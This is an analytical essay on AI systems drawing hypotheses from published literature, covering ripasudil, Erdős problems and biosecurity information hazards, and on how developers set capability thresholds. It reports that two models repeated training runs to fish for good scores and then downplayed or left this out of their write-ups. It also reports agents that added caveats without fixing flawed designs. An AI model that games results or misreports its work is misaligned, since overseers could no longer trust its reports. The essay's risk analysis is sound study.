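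This is an ABC argument, with ROCK inhibitors as A, the clearing of debris as B and the eye disease as C. Ghareeb and colleagues write that Robin was the first to propose these drugs for the dry form of the disease because of their effect on clearing. This novelty is narrow, because others had already proposed ROCK inhibitors for the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. When the researchers checked where Robin had got the idea, they found a paper showing that Y-27632 improves clearing in cells from human donors. They also cite that paper, along with two others, for the claim that clearing declines with age and in people with the disease. The research behind the two halves of this argument may therefore have been much less separate than the research on Raynaud's and fish oil.

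The abstract describes ripasudil as a "novel treatment" that Robin "identified and validated", which is much too strong. The experiment only measured how many tiny fluorescent beads the cells swallowed in a dish. Robin's analysis found a 7.5-fold increase with ripasudil, about four times the 1.75-fold increase that a human analysis of the same experiment found. Analysts have to decide which cells to count, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that such choices vary between people and between runs of Robin.

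Nobody has shown that helping these cells clear debris would protect sight. The argument for fish oil had the same gap. If poor clearing is a result of the eye disease rather than a cause, ripasudil could improve clearing as Robin predicted and still not help patients. Doctors already know how to give ripasudil safely in the eye, so a trial should be easier than for a new drug.

People also did more than the word "autonomously" in the abstract suggests. They chose the disease, decided which drugs to test and ran the experiments. Robin had suggested a more realistic material, but they used beads because they had them. Robin's data analysis depended heavily on instructions written by experts. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in scientific discovery, classes both Robin and Co-Scientist as systems that still work under expert oversight.

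### Hypotheses from Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and called it the company's first model to consistently produce new and compelling scientific hypotheses. Anthropic's scientists compared its molecular biology hypotheses with those from the company's less capable Opus models, without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred the Mythos hypotheses about 80% of the time and sent several for laboratory testing.

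The blind comparison is good evidence that Mythos 5 writes more convincing hypotheses than earlier models, but not that those hypotheses are true. Experts can be wrong about what looks promising, as Peltz's two drugs show, and a better model may be better at making a weak idea sound plausible.

One hypothesis from Mythos 5, a new mechanism for a protein in *E. coli*, has some outside support, because a laboratory working independently on the same problem later reported results that agreed with it. In one respect this is a stronger test than the one at Imperial, because the people who asked the question presumably didn't know the answer. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't name the study, so outsiders can't check how closely its results match the hypothesis or whether any hints of them were already public. The announcement also doesn't give the total number of hypotheses, and if there were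 several hundred, one success might be luck.

The same announcement describes a week of largely independent genomics work in which Mythos 5 assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then trained a small program that outperformed one published in *Science*. That may be the more impressive achievement, but it is primary research because the result came from new computation.

### Old solutions to open problems

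The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists them and records which are still open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems.

GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems, in some cases decades earlier. Bloom had not come across their work. He called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. A few days before, Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had described a similar find more carefully, saying that GPT-5 had settled one problem by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier.

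GPT-5 had retrieved existing solutions. This was still useful, because it can save a mathematician from spending a year on a problem that has already been solved. Some of the solutions were hard to find because the papers containing them used different terms or were about something else. A model like GPT-5 might also have helped researchers find Vosgerau's article on magnesium.

People found the mistake quickly because Bloom keeps a list and mathematicians usually agree on what counts as a solution. Biology has nothing comparable. No website records whether anyone has suggested a ROCK inhibitor for a certain eye disease, and the suggestion might be in a patent, a conference abstract or the last paragraph of a paper on something else. A claim that an AI system was the first to propose something in medicine therefore usually means that the researchers looked for an earlier proposal and didn't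 find one.

### New results in mathematics

Models have since solved problems that really were open. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Mathematicians had been trying to settle the conjecture since 1946, so the answer is unlikely to have been in an overlooked paper.

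Results like this refute the claim that language models can only repeat their training data. One could still argue that they only combine known methods. There is no sharp line between combining and inventing, since any proof uses some earlier mathematics, but at least one of the proofs did combine known methods. GPT-5.4 Pro proved a result on a subject that Erdős had opened up in a 1935 paper. Everyone since then had begun by turning the question into one about probability, which was such a natural step that nobody seems to have questioned it. The model skipped that step and used the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool in the study of prime numbers. People had overlooked this approach out of habit. This resembles the tail hypothesis, where Co-Scientist may also have succeeded by ignoring an assumption that the experts shared.

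Mathematicians can check a proof without doing an experiment, so models' success in mathematics doesn't mean they are about to do the same for medicine. Increasingly, a computer can do the checking. Google DeepMind describes how a model can write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Checking can also be easy without Lean. Terence Tao noted that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which came from a Claude model in 2026, takes very little time to verify, although a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

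A proof checker rejects every false proof, and literature-based discovery has no equivalent. Even if a model makes a million bad attempts, a proof that passes the checker is correct, provided that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Developers can also use the checker during training to reward the model for correct proofs.

A theorem also follows with certainty from axioms and proved results, whereas a biological hypothesis is an uncertain inference from findings that may not replicate. The models' successes in mathematics are therefore good evidence that they can find connections experts have missed, but weak evidence that their hypotheses about drugs will be right.

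Some researchers expect part of the progress in mathematics to carry over to other sciences. Google DeepMind's Aletheia pairs a model that writes proofs in ordinary language with another that looks for flaws and sends the proof back for revision. In February 2026, mathematicians tested AI systems on ten research problems they had kept unpublished, and Aletheia solved six within a week, more than any other system. Thang Luong, who led the work, sees mathematics as a testbed for the rest of science. A model that can check informal arguments might well catch faulty reasoning in biology too, but checking the reasoning would not show whether a drug works.

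### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Google DeepMind calls its AI agents "conjecture machines" because they make ideas easy to produce but leave testing about as slow and expensive as before. Automated laboratories may help, and several companies are building them, but they are costly and suit only some kinds of research. They also don't make cells grow faster. The company has started giving outside scientists money for experiments along with access to Co-Scientist, which suggests it doesn't expect the hypotheses to be much use without experiments.

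In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists thought that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that as AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

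These are the scientists' own estimates, and a backlog can grow for other reasons, such as a cut in funding. A longer list is not necessarily worse, because if AI adds better hypotheses than the ones already there, scientists can test those first and learn more from the same number of experiments. But good ideas will take longer to reach the laboratory if AI mostly adds plausible hypotheses that turn out to be wrong. Peltz's comparison addressed whether a model's hypotheses are better by testing them alongside a scientist's, but it would take far more than five drugs to find out.

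## When is a conclusion assembled from published findings dangerous?

The method Swanson used to connect fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome would work just as well for someone who wanted to cause harm. That person could ask which published findings, taken together, suggest a way to hurt people, and a model that is good at finding treatments would probably be good at answering. The usual term for this kind of risk is "information hazard", which Bostrom (2011) introduced in *Information Hazards* to mean a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it.

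Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, sorted information hazards by the kind of information that spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which a skilled person may be able to develop without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out that a known idea is especially powerful. A conclusion that a model draws from several papers will usually be an idea hazard at most, because the papers can't contain the details of something nobody has done. Many new hypotheses are false, and a false conclusion isn't an information hazard in Bostrom's sense.

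The argument that language models make such conclusions dangerous has five premises:

1. Some harmful conclusions follow from published findings that are harmless singly.
2. Assembling them takes so much work, and knowledge of so many fields, that hardly anyone has done it.
3. Models make that work much cheaper.
4. Somebody who wants to do harm lacks only the conclusion, and already has the skill, materials and money to act on it.
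5. Defenders gain less from the conclusion than attackers do, or gain it later.

If any of the first four premises is false, this danger disappears. If the literature contains no harmful conclusions, there is nothing to find. If people could already assemble them easily, or if models don't make it easier, models change nothing. If the would-be attacker also lacks materials, the conclusion is no use to them. The fifth premise determines whether the harm outweighs the good.

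The first four conditions must also hold for the same conclusion and the same people, which is a demanding requirement. A government weapons programme may have the money and materials, but it can also pay scientists to read the literature, so it has less need of a language model. A lone amateur would struggle to assemble the conclusion, and even more to use it. The argument applies mainly to people in between, who could carry out a plan they would not have thought of.

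Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first four premises has a 50% chance of being true of a given conclusion if the premises before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then about 6%. But the literature might contain many harmful conclusions, and only one has to satisfy all four premises. With 20 independent conclusions, the chance that at least one does is about 72%. In reality the conclusions would not be independent. For example, if no hostile group has the necessary skill and materials, the argument may fail for all 20.

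### Harmless parts and a harmful whole

Suppose the phone book lists a family's address, a neighbour has mentioned online that the family is abroad until Sunday, and an old photograph shows which flowerpot hides the spare key. None of these facts is much use to a burglar without the others.

American officials have long applied the same reasoning to secrets. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allowed them to classify a collection of unclassified items if together the items reveal a relationship that none of them reveals separately, and that relationship would itself qualify as secret. This rule is very close to the definition of latent knowledge. The previous version of the order contained the same rule. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US Navy told its classifiers to consider such compilations because it was storing and transmitting so much data.

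Some specialists think the rule is a mistake. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Arvin Quist argues that simply collecting unclassified items should never make them secret. He reasons that releasing an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so releasing many of them does none either. But this assumes that each item does its damage separately, whereas the burglar's three facts do theirs in combination.

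Quist argues more convincingly that if unclassified items reveal a secret when someone puts them together, an official misjudged at least one of them. In Quist's view, officials should assume that every reader is an expert who knows everything already released, and should hold back the item that would reveal the secret. This is sensible advice for an agency that controls all the items, but it doesn't help with science, where thousands of laboratories have already published their findings and nobody can take them back. Obama's order covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls, and it forbids classifying basic research that has no clear connection with national security.

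Quist also distinguishes a mere collection, such as a directory, from one that required expert judgement, such as a review article that separates reliable results from unreliable ones. The review adds something that its sources did not contain, and officials can classify that addition if it is sensitive. Literature synthesis is much more like the review than the directory.

In American law, the mosaic theory holds that harmless pieces of information can be revealing when combined. In 1982, William Webster, then director of the FBI, wrote about a test called Operation Mosaic. As the D.C. Circuit's *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* recounts, he described how someone could combine innocuous records the FBI had released with other records, or with their own knowledge, to expose the bureau's sources and investigations.

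Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, points out that nobody disputes the theory as a description of the world, but that people usually use it to argue for something, such as withholding information. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, calls it "essentially valid" but complains that agencies have used it in ways nobody can disprove. An agency that refuses to release a harmless-looking record can't explain the danger without describing what the record would reveal when combined with other information, so a judge has little basis for assessing the claim.

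A researcher who finds a dangerous conclusion in the published literature has a good reason to keep quiet about it, so the public sees few examples and can't easily tell a well-founded warning about AI and biology from an exaggerated one. Harmless findings can together support a harmful conclusion, but there is no good public estimate of how often they do.

### How much work does assembly take?

In 1964, Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, began a secret experiment in which recent physics PhDs tried to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. The laboratory called it the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown country that might be next to build a bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, reports that the physicists arrived at a credible design in about three years. For most of the project, two physicists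 worked on it at a time, and the total effort was about three person-years.

This was a small effort by official standards. Quist mentions a Manhattan Project guideline that treated 15 person-years as substantial when officials were considering what to declassify. But all three physicists were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report, doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded. The three also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not known.

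The managers communicated with the physicists about the work only in writing, so that they wouldn't accidentally give hints through their facial expressions. Backtests of language models need a similar precaution.

The experiment is strong evidence that public sources can be enough to reach a conclusion that a government considers secret. But the physicists also did their own calculations on the laboratory's computers, which is primary research, so the experiment was not purely literature synthesis.

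The best-known legal case came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a freelance writer. Morland said he had relied entirely on unclassified sources. The government asked a court to stop publication, claiming that it could restrict even public information that became dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated."

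In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) agreed to block the article and stressed the skill that had gone into it. Morland had to know enough to separate relevant information from irrelevant, and had to ask the right questions or make the right guesses. Warren thought the article could let a medium-sized country skip the "blind alleys" that slow a weapons programme. He gave the example of nuclear physicists in the 1930s who all missed an error for about a year, although the idea they needed later seemed elementary.

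The case is weaker evidence of what a reader could work out alone than it first appears, because Morland's article may have been partly leaked. Warren found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, and Hans Bethe, a leading physicist, had told the court much the same. Babcock and O'Toole (1979), in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, reported that officials suspected sympathetic government scientists of helping the people who wrote about the bomb, though those writers denied it.

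Later events suggest that assembling the secret was not very hard for people who knew there was something to find. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, physicists at another government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. A newspaper also printed a private citizen's letter that disclosed the secret itself. The government dropped its case, and Morland's article appeared in November 1979. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable.

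Models greatly reduce the reading needed to assemble a conclusion from published findings, but they help much less with choosing which conclusion to rely on. SKiM-GPT got through in minutes what took each expert a working day. Penadés could tell which of Co-Scientist's five hypotheses was right only because his laboratory had already done the experiments. Someone without those results would have had to rely on the system's own ranking.

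### If it is already public, where is the harm?

Many people doubt that a model trained only on public text can add to the danger. In January 2024, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology said that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon because they offered nothing new beyond the internet. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) quote the commission in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and reach a similar conclusion about the models then available. They argue that the proper measure is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools.

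Marginal risk is the right measure, and it makes the objection convincing for any fact that a person could find in a minute with a search engine. Latent knowledge is different, because a search for the conclusion would find nothing. Published findings can be available for years before anyone combines them, as happened with the papers on fish oil and Raynaud's.

Another problem with the objection is that if putting public findings together added nothing, review articles, textbooks and Co-Scientist would be useless to scientists. Synthesis helps scientists a great deal, so it probably gives some help to people with bad intentions too, although scientists have colleagues, laboratories and funding to make use of what they find.

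Even when a conclusion is already in print, a model might help someone by saving time, which could matter a lot to a small group. A rich government could pay for the three person-years that the Livermore project took, so it would gain speed rather than a new ability.

A model can also help an adversary by pointing out the most promising options, even if all of them are public. Bostrom observes that there are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary has to search through them for one that would work. The model's suggestions make that search easier only if they really are promising. A group that trusted a bad suggestion might waste years on it.

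A novice also has to work out what to believe. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) notes that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website can't help a reader who gets stuck. A model can compare sources and answer follow-up questions. But models also make mistakes that a novice would have little chance of noticing, and the model behind Theorizer was most overconfident about its novel theories.

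Finally, Warren thought that knowing what to ask was part of Morland's achievement. Models can suggest questions, but so far their best results in biology have come from questions or goals that scientists supplied. The need to know what to ask becomes a weaker protection as models can do more without that guidance.

### Is the conclusion all that anyone lacks?

This seems to me the weakest premise, and a great deal depends on it.

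A conclusion about how to do harm is useful only to someone with the skill, equipment, materials and money to act on it.

Both nuclear cases show how large the gap can be. The Livermore physicists never built anything. Their report estimated that a plant to produce the nuclear material would cost about $60 million in 1960s money, plus roughly $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. The National Security Archive still regards access to that material as the main barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. He noted that only five countries had one 26 years after the first, and took this as a sign that the information was hard to get, but it could equally be a sign that the factories were hard to build.

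Dangerous conclusions may be easier to act on in biology, which has no obvious equivalent of a $60 million plant. Anthropic argues that cheaper services and standardised equipment have already lowered some material barriers. Peppin and colleagues reply that information is only an early step in a process that runs from an intention to an idea to physical production and release. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials for the later steps.

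That figure is reassuring about amateurs, but less so about the 30,000, who might lack only an idea. Very few of them will want to hurt anyone, and those who do may be able to find an idea without a model. But a specialist in one field could easily be unaware of a finding in another.

The barriers to acting on a conclusion also change. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* describes a framework from the US National Academies that identifies bottlenecks so that analysts can watch for advances that remove them. A conclusion that is harmless today because nobody can act on it might become dangerous when a technique gets cheaper, even if nothing more is published about it.

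### Can a model put practical skill into words?

The most disputed barrier is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. An experienced laboratory worker may notice from a slight change in appearance that something has gone wrong, and may never have tried to explain how. Reading alone won't help much with work that depends on this kind of skill. Frank made this point about the Livermore experiment. He said that people after the war believed the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper, but most technical people thought understanding was much harder to pass on.

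Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, of the research organisation RAND, think this is false comfort. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises their argument that what people call tacit knowledge is a collection of separate abilities, such as choosing between methods or working out why a step failed, and that a model may be able to give explicit guidance on each. Knowledge is no longer tacit once someone has put it into words. Brent and McKelvey also point to a past attacker with no scientific training who taught himself difficult technical work, mostly from online sources.

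This argument is persuasive for knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down, but less so for knowledge that is hard to describe. A beginner who has memorised a cyclist's explanation of how to balance will still fall off. A model also depends on what the user reports, and a novice may not notice the detail that an expert would have asked about. The attacker's case suggests that persistence can overcome a lack of training. But he succeeded before modern language models existed, so his case is poor evidence that the lack of a model was holding such people back.

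A small laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024 supports the same conclusion. All eight participants, including those who had only the internet, did surprisingly well at some fairly basic tasks. Tacit knowledge may therefore be less of an obstacle than many people assume. Eight people doing basic work can't settle the question for harder tasks, but larger tests measure uplift directly.

A language model could be dangerous because it coaches a novice through practical work, even if the method is decades old, or because it finds a harmful new conclusion that a skilled user could act on without coaching. Evidence for one of these dangers is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. They are connected, though, because the less a lack of tacit knowledge holds people back, the more people could do harm once they had a harmful idea.

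### When does openness favour defenders?

Defenders can also use a conclusion that would help an attacker. Literature synthesis has already suggested drugs for leukaemia, liver scarring and an eye disease, and some of these drugs have worked in cells. If a model connects a harmful effect with the process in the body that causes it, the next search might find an existing drug that blocks that process. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* credits research in immunology, virology and related fields with greatly improving the world's preparation for pandemics. A rule that prevented models from combining findings in these fields would therefore also harm people, although nobody would be able to identify them.

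Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on the field. For published AI research, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* identifies several factors, including whether an adequate defence is possible and whether people outside the scientific community would discover the knowledge anyway. It warns against assuming that the answer for computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders, also holds for AI research.

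Software is a special case because a company that learns of a flaw can often write a correction within days and send it to millions of machines. When someone learns that a disease could be made worse, somebody has to develop a treatment or vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. If an attacker needs one year to act on a published conclusion and defenders need three, there is a two-year gap in which people are unprotected. There may be no gap if a suitable drug is already in pharmacies.

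Defenders far outnumber attackers, have more money, and can share results and run trials openly. Some defences, such as better ventilation, work against many diseases, so defenders don't need to know every possible threat in advance. Such defences reduce the harm that a new conclusion could do, but they also reduce what defenders gain from publishing it.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, recommend estimating how much a piece of new information would help good and bad actors, then disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. For example, a researcher who reached a dangerous conclusion could tell people who develop treatments and publish only once a treatment existed. Waiting works only while few others are likely to reach the same conclusion. Once any competent user of a model could find it in an afternoon, withholding it would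 do little to stop attackers and could leave defenders unaware of a threat they might have prepared for.

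## How does this risk differ from that of models doing primary research?

A model could also help someone cause harm by doing primary research, which produces new evidence instead of combining old findings. This requires different abilities and gives outsiders different chances to notice, though people who worry about AI and science often treat the two risks as the same.

| | Literature synthesis | Primary research |
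|---|---|---|
| What the model must do | Find relevant findings and judge which ones fit together | Design experiments, interpret the results and change course when they fail |
| Equipment | A computer | Usually a laboratory, materials and skilled staff, but in some fields only computers |
| How someone checks the conclusion | Against the papers | Against new observations |
| Who gains most | People who could act on an idea but don't have one | People who have an idea and the means to test it |
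| How novel the harm can be | Limited by what is already in print | Could depend on facts that nobody knew |
| How it spreads | Anyone with the same papers and a similar model could reach it independently | Others have to learn the result or repeat the work |
| Where an outsider could notice | In the conversation, if anyone is monitoring it | Orders, laboratory staff, review boards, failed trials |

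### Traces, errors and limits

A group doing biology experiments has to buy materials, find somewhere to work and recruit people with the right skills, all of which leave traces that others may notice. A supplier may question an order, or a colleague may wonder what an experiment is for. No single trace is a reliable warning, because people planning harm won't submit their plans to a review board and some could hide behind a legitimate job, but a project leaves many traces. If it leaves 20 and each has an independent 5% chance of alerting someone, the chance that at least one does is 64%. These figures are made up, and the chances are probably not independent, since a group that is good at hiding one trace is probably good at hiding the rest.

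Synthesis can happen in one conversation with a chatbot. The papers are public, and a question that leads to a harmful conclusion may look much like one that leads to a treatment. The company that runs the model may be the only outsider that could notice, and there is no such company when the user runs an open model on their own computer.

In biology, though, acting on a conclusion requires physical work that leaves the usual traces, so drawing conclusions from published papers hides the planning of an attack better than the attack itself.

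The user also gets no warning when synthesis goes wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a model built for biological research, notes that errors compound over the steps of an experimental project. If a project has ten steps and each works half the time, it has about a one in a thousand chance of succeeding on the first attempt. At 90% per step, the chance is 35%. Experimenters get around this by noticing which step failed and repeating it. Someone who has only read papers can't do that, because they can't tell whether a hypothesis is false until somebody tests it.

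Synthesis is also limited by what scientists have published. For example, the museum could not have learned from reading how many growth rings were in the panel of its seascape. Primary research doesn't have this limit, so it could lead to worse surprises in the long run. But each new paper gives models more to synthesize, and it is easier for a laboratory to keep its own dangerous discovery secret than for anyone to keep secret a conclusion that follows from public papers.

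### How well do models do research on their own?

Models are better at running experiments towards a clear goal than at deciding what is worth investigating. Most of the evidence for this comes from AI research, where experiments need only computers.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments. Its eight tasks include selecting training data for a language model. The model under test designs each experiment and interprets the results, while the same second model always writes and runs the code. This separates judgement about experiments from programming skill. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used in AI.

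Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt at each task as the standard. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning it would need about 17 hours of chip time to match what the expert achieved in 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead could be small. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

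The models' final scores improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' about every 15 months. So models have improved more in how fast they reach a given result than in how good their results are. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the tasks also had clear scores and gave quick feedback. An experiment on living cells may take weeks and give an ambiguous answer.

Models did much worse when they had to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 on general release, could invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. Neither model had seen that technique, and each had 3,000 hours of chip time. Sol's best attempt seems to have copied older methods. It achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment, and 15% after allowing for how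 much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique didn't help at all.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Any scientist using such a model, honest or malicious, would have to check everything it reported.

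The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included descriptions of the human technique, but neither model fully matched it. This result covers only one technique, but it suggests that a model may find the right conclusion in the literature and still be unable to use it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days for each question and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors graded the results as they would conference submissions and firmly rejected both.

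The agents' initial ideas closely resembled those of the original authors, but the agents dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised a study's design, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for using the model unspent. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach, and two papers is a very small sample. Still, the agents did best at proposing directions, the part of the work most like synthesis, and worst at learning from results, which distinguishes primary research from synthesis.

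Models also seem to have trouble choosing specific ideas. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write over 90,000 research proposals based on literature from up to 2025, then compared them with what scientists published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions well but fell far short on concrete approaches. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

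Despite these weaknesses, there is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated this at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration.

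The agents in the two failed research tests worked alone. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* explains that at AI companies, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. So a model that can't do good research by itself may still make a team of experts much faster. The same would apply to experts with harmful aims, though in biology they would still have to wait for their experiments.

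### How developers draw the line

AI companies have set thresholds of model ability at which they take extra precautions, and some of these distinguish known weapons from novel ones. Anthropic calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, such a model must be able to integrate the published record and give the kind of guidance that a typical expert could. Anthropic calls this "a necessary condition", so other barriers, such as obtaining materials, may remain.

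CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic has had trouble defining it. Under the April definition, a model reached CB-2 if it could significantly help an expert-backed team to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that many models already gave such teams "significant help" in the literal sense, by making them more productive in general. By June, when Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, it had changed the definition to cover models that could stand in for the scarce specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

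Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. One main reason was that Mythos 5 reliably recombined and extended published knowledge but rarely produced anything reviewers considered truly novel. Another was that the model tended to go along with a flawed plan even when it had spotted the flaw. Both weaknesses resemble those of the agents that failed at open-ended AI research.

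The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides the risk in a similar way, into High and Critical levels. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can help novices create known threats. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. This last ability comes close to primary research by a machine.

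OpenAI classed GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High but not Critical in June 2026. OpenAI's tests cover more than published knowledge. For one of them, scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories, none of which were available online, and asked the model why particular attempts had gone wrong. A model that remembered every published paper could still do badly on this test.

In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind instead set one level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, based on how much severe harm a model's help could add, regardless of whether the weapon was known or novel. It set separate levels for accelerating and automating AI research. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists neither as reached.

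Anthropic's separate threshold for automated research addresses primary research more directly than CB-2 does. It covers fields where fast progress could threaten international security, including weapons development and AI itself. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached this threshold. In July, Anthropic changed the policy so that a model reaches it when AI progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

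It makes sense that AI research would accelerate first, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can score many of its experiments. Rapid progress there is therefore only weak evidence that models will soon do primary research in biology.

### New conclusions from old papers

A conclusion like Swanson's is new, but every finding behind it is already in print, so it is neither clearly known nor clearly novel. A harmful conclusion reached in the same way could fall between the two thresholds. CB-1 wouldn't cover it, because nobody would have known of the weapon. The June version of CB-2 might not cover it either, because that definition depends on replacing scarce specialists, and Swanson was not a specialist in Raynaud's or fish oil. A model could supply a missing connection to a team that already had all the specialists it needed, without replacing any of them.

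Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 partly because the model relied on recombining published knowledge. That reasoning is fair for most recombinations, which are obvious, wrong or useless. But a model can find something new by recombining published findings, as Co-Scientist did with its hypothesis about bacterial DNA, which was new to everyone outside Penadés's group.

It might be better to ask what a conclusion would let someone do that they couldn't do before, wherever the conclusion came from. Google DeepMind's level and Anthropic's April definition of CB-2 come closer to this, since both depend on the harm that could follow. But this is hard to measure. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test whether the biological designs Mythos 5 produced would work, and no company should build a weapon to find out. Judging whether a model can replace a specialist is easier, because specialists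 can read its answers.

### Choosing the next experiment

Synthesis and primary research are also hard to separate when a model reads the literature and tells an expert which experiment to run. For example, a chemist might have ten possible recipes for a new glue, only one of which works, and each might take three months to test. If the chemist tries them in random order, finding the right one takes 5.5 tests on average, or more than 16 months. If a model can narrow the list to two, the average is 1.5 tests, or four and a half months.

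The model in this example hasn't produced any new evidence, but it has eliminated the need for nearly three-quarters of the primary research. It has also removed many of the traces that research leaves, since the chemist places fewer orders and the average number of failed tests falls from 4.5 to 0.5. If the goal were a weapon instead of a glue, outsiders would have fewer chances to notice, and the thresholds for automated research would not apply because a person did the experiments.

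All this depends on the model choosing well. If the right recipe is not on its shortlist, the chemist loses six months and then has to start on the other eight. Only one of the five drugs on Robin's first shortlist worked. An expert can cross out bad suggestions before testing them. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, participants needed their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation, so this kind of help probably benefits experts most.

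### When reasoning is enough

In fields where reasoning and computation can complete the work, many of the differences between synthesis and primary research disappear. In July 2026, Anthropic showed this with an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a method that lets a computer confirm that a message or website is genuine. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as an experimental scheme, meant to stay secure even against quantum computers. It was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

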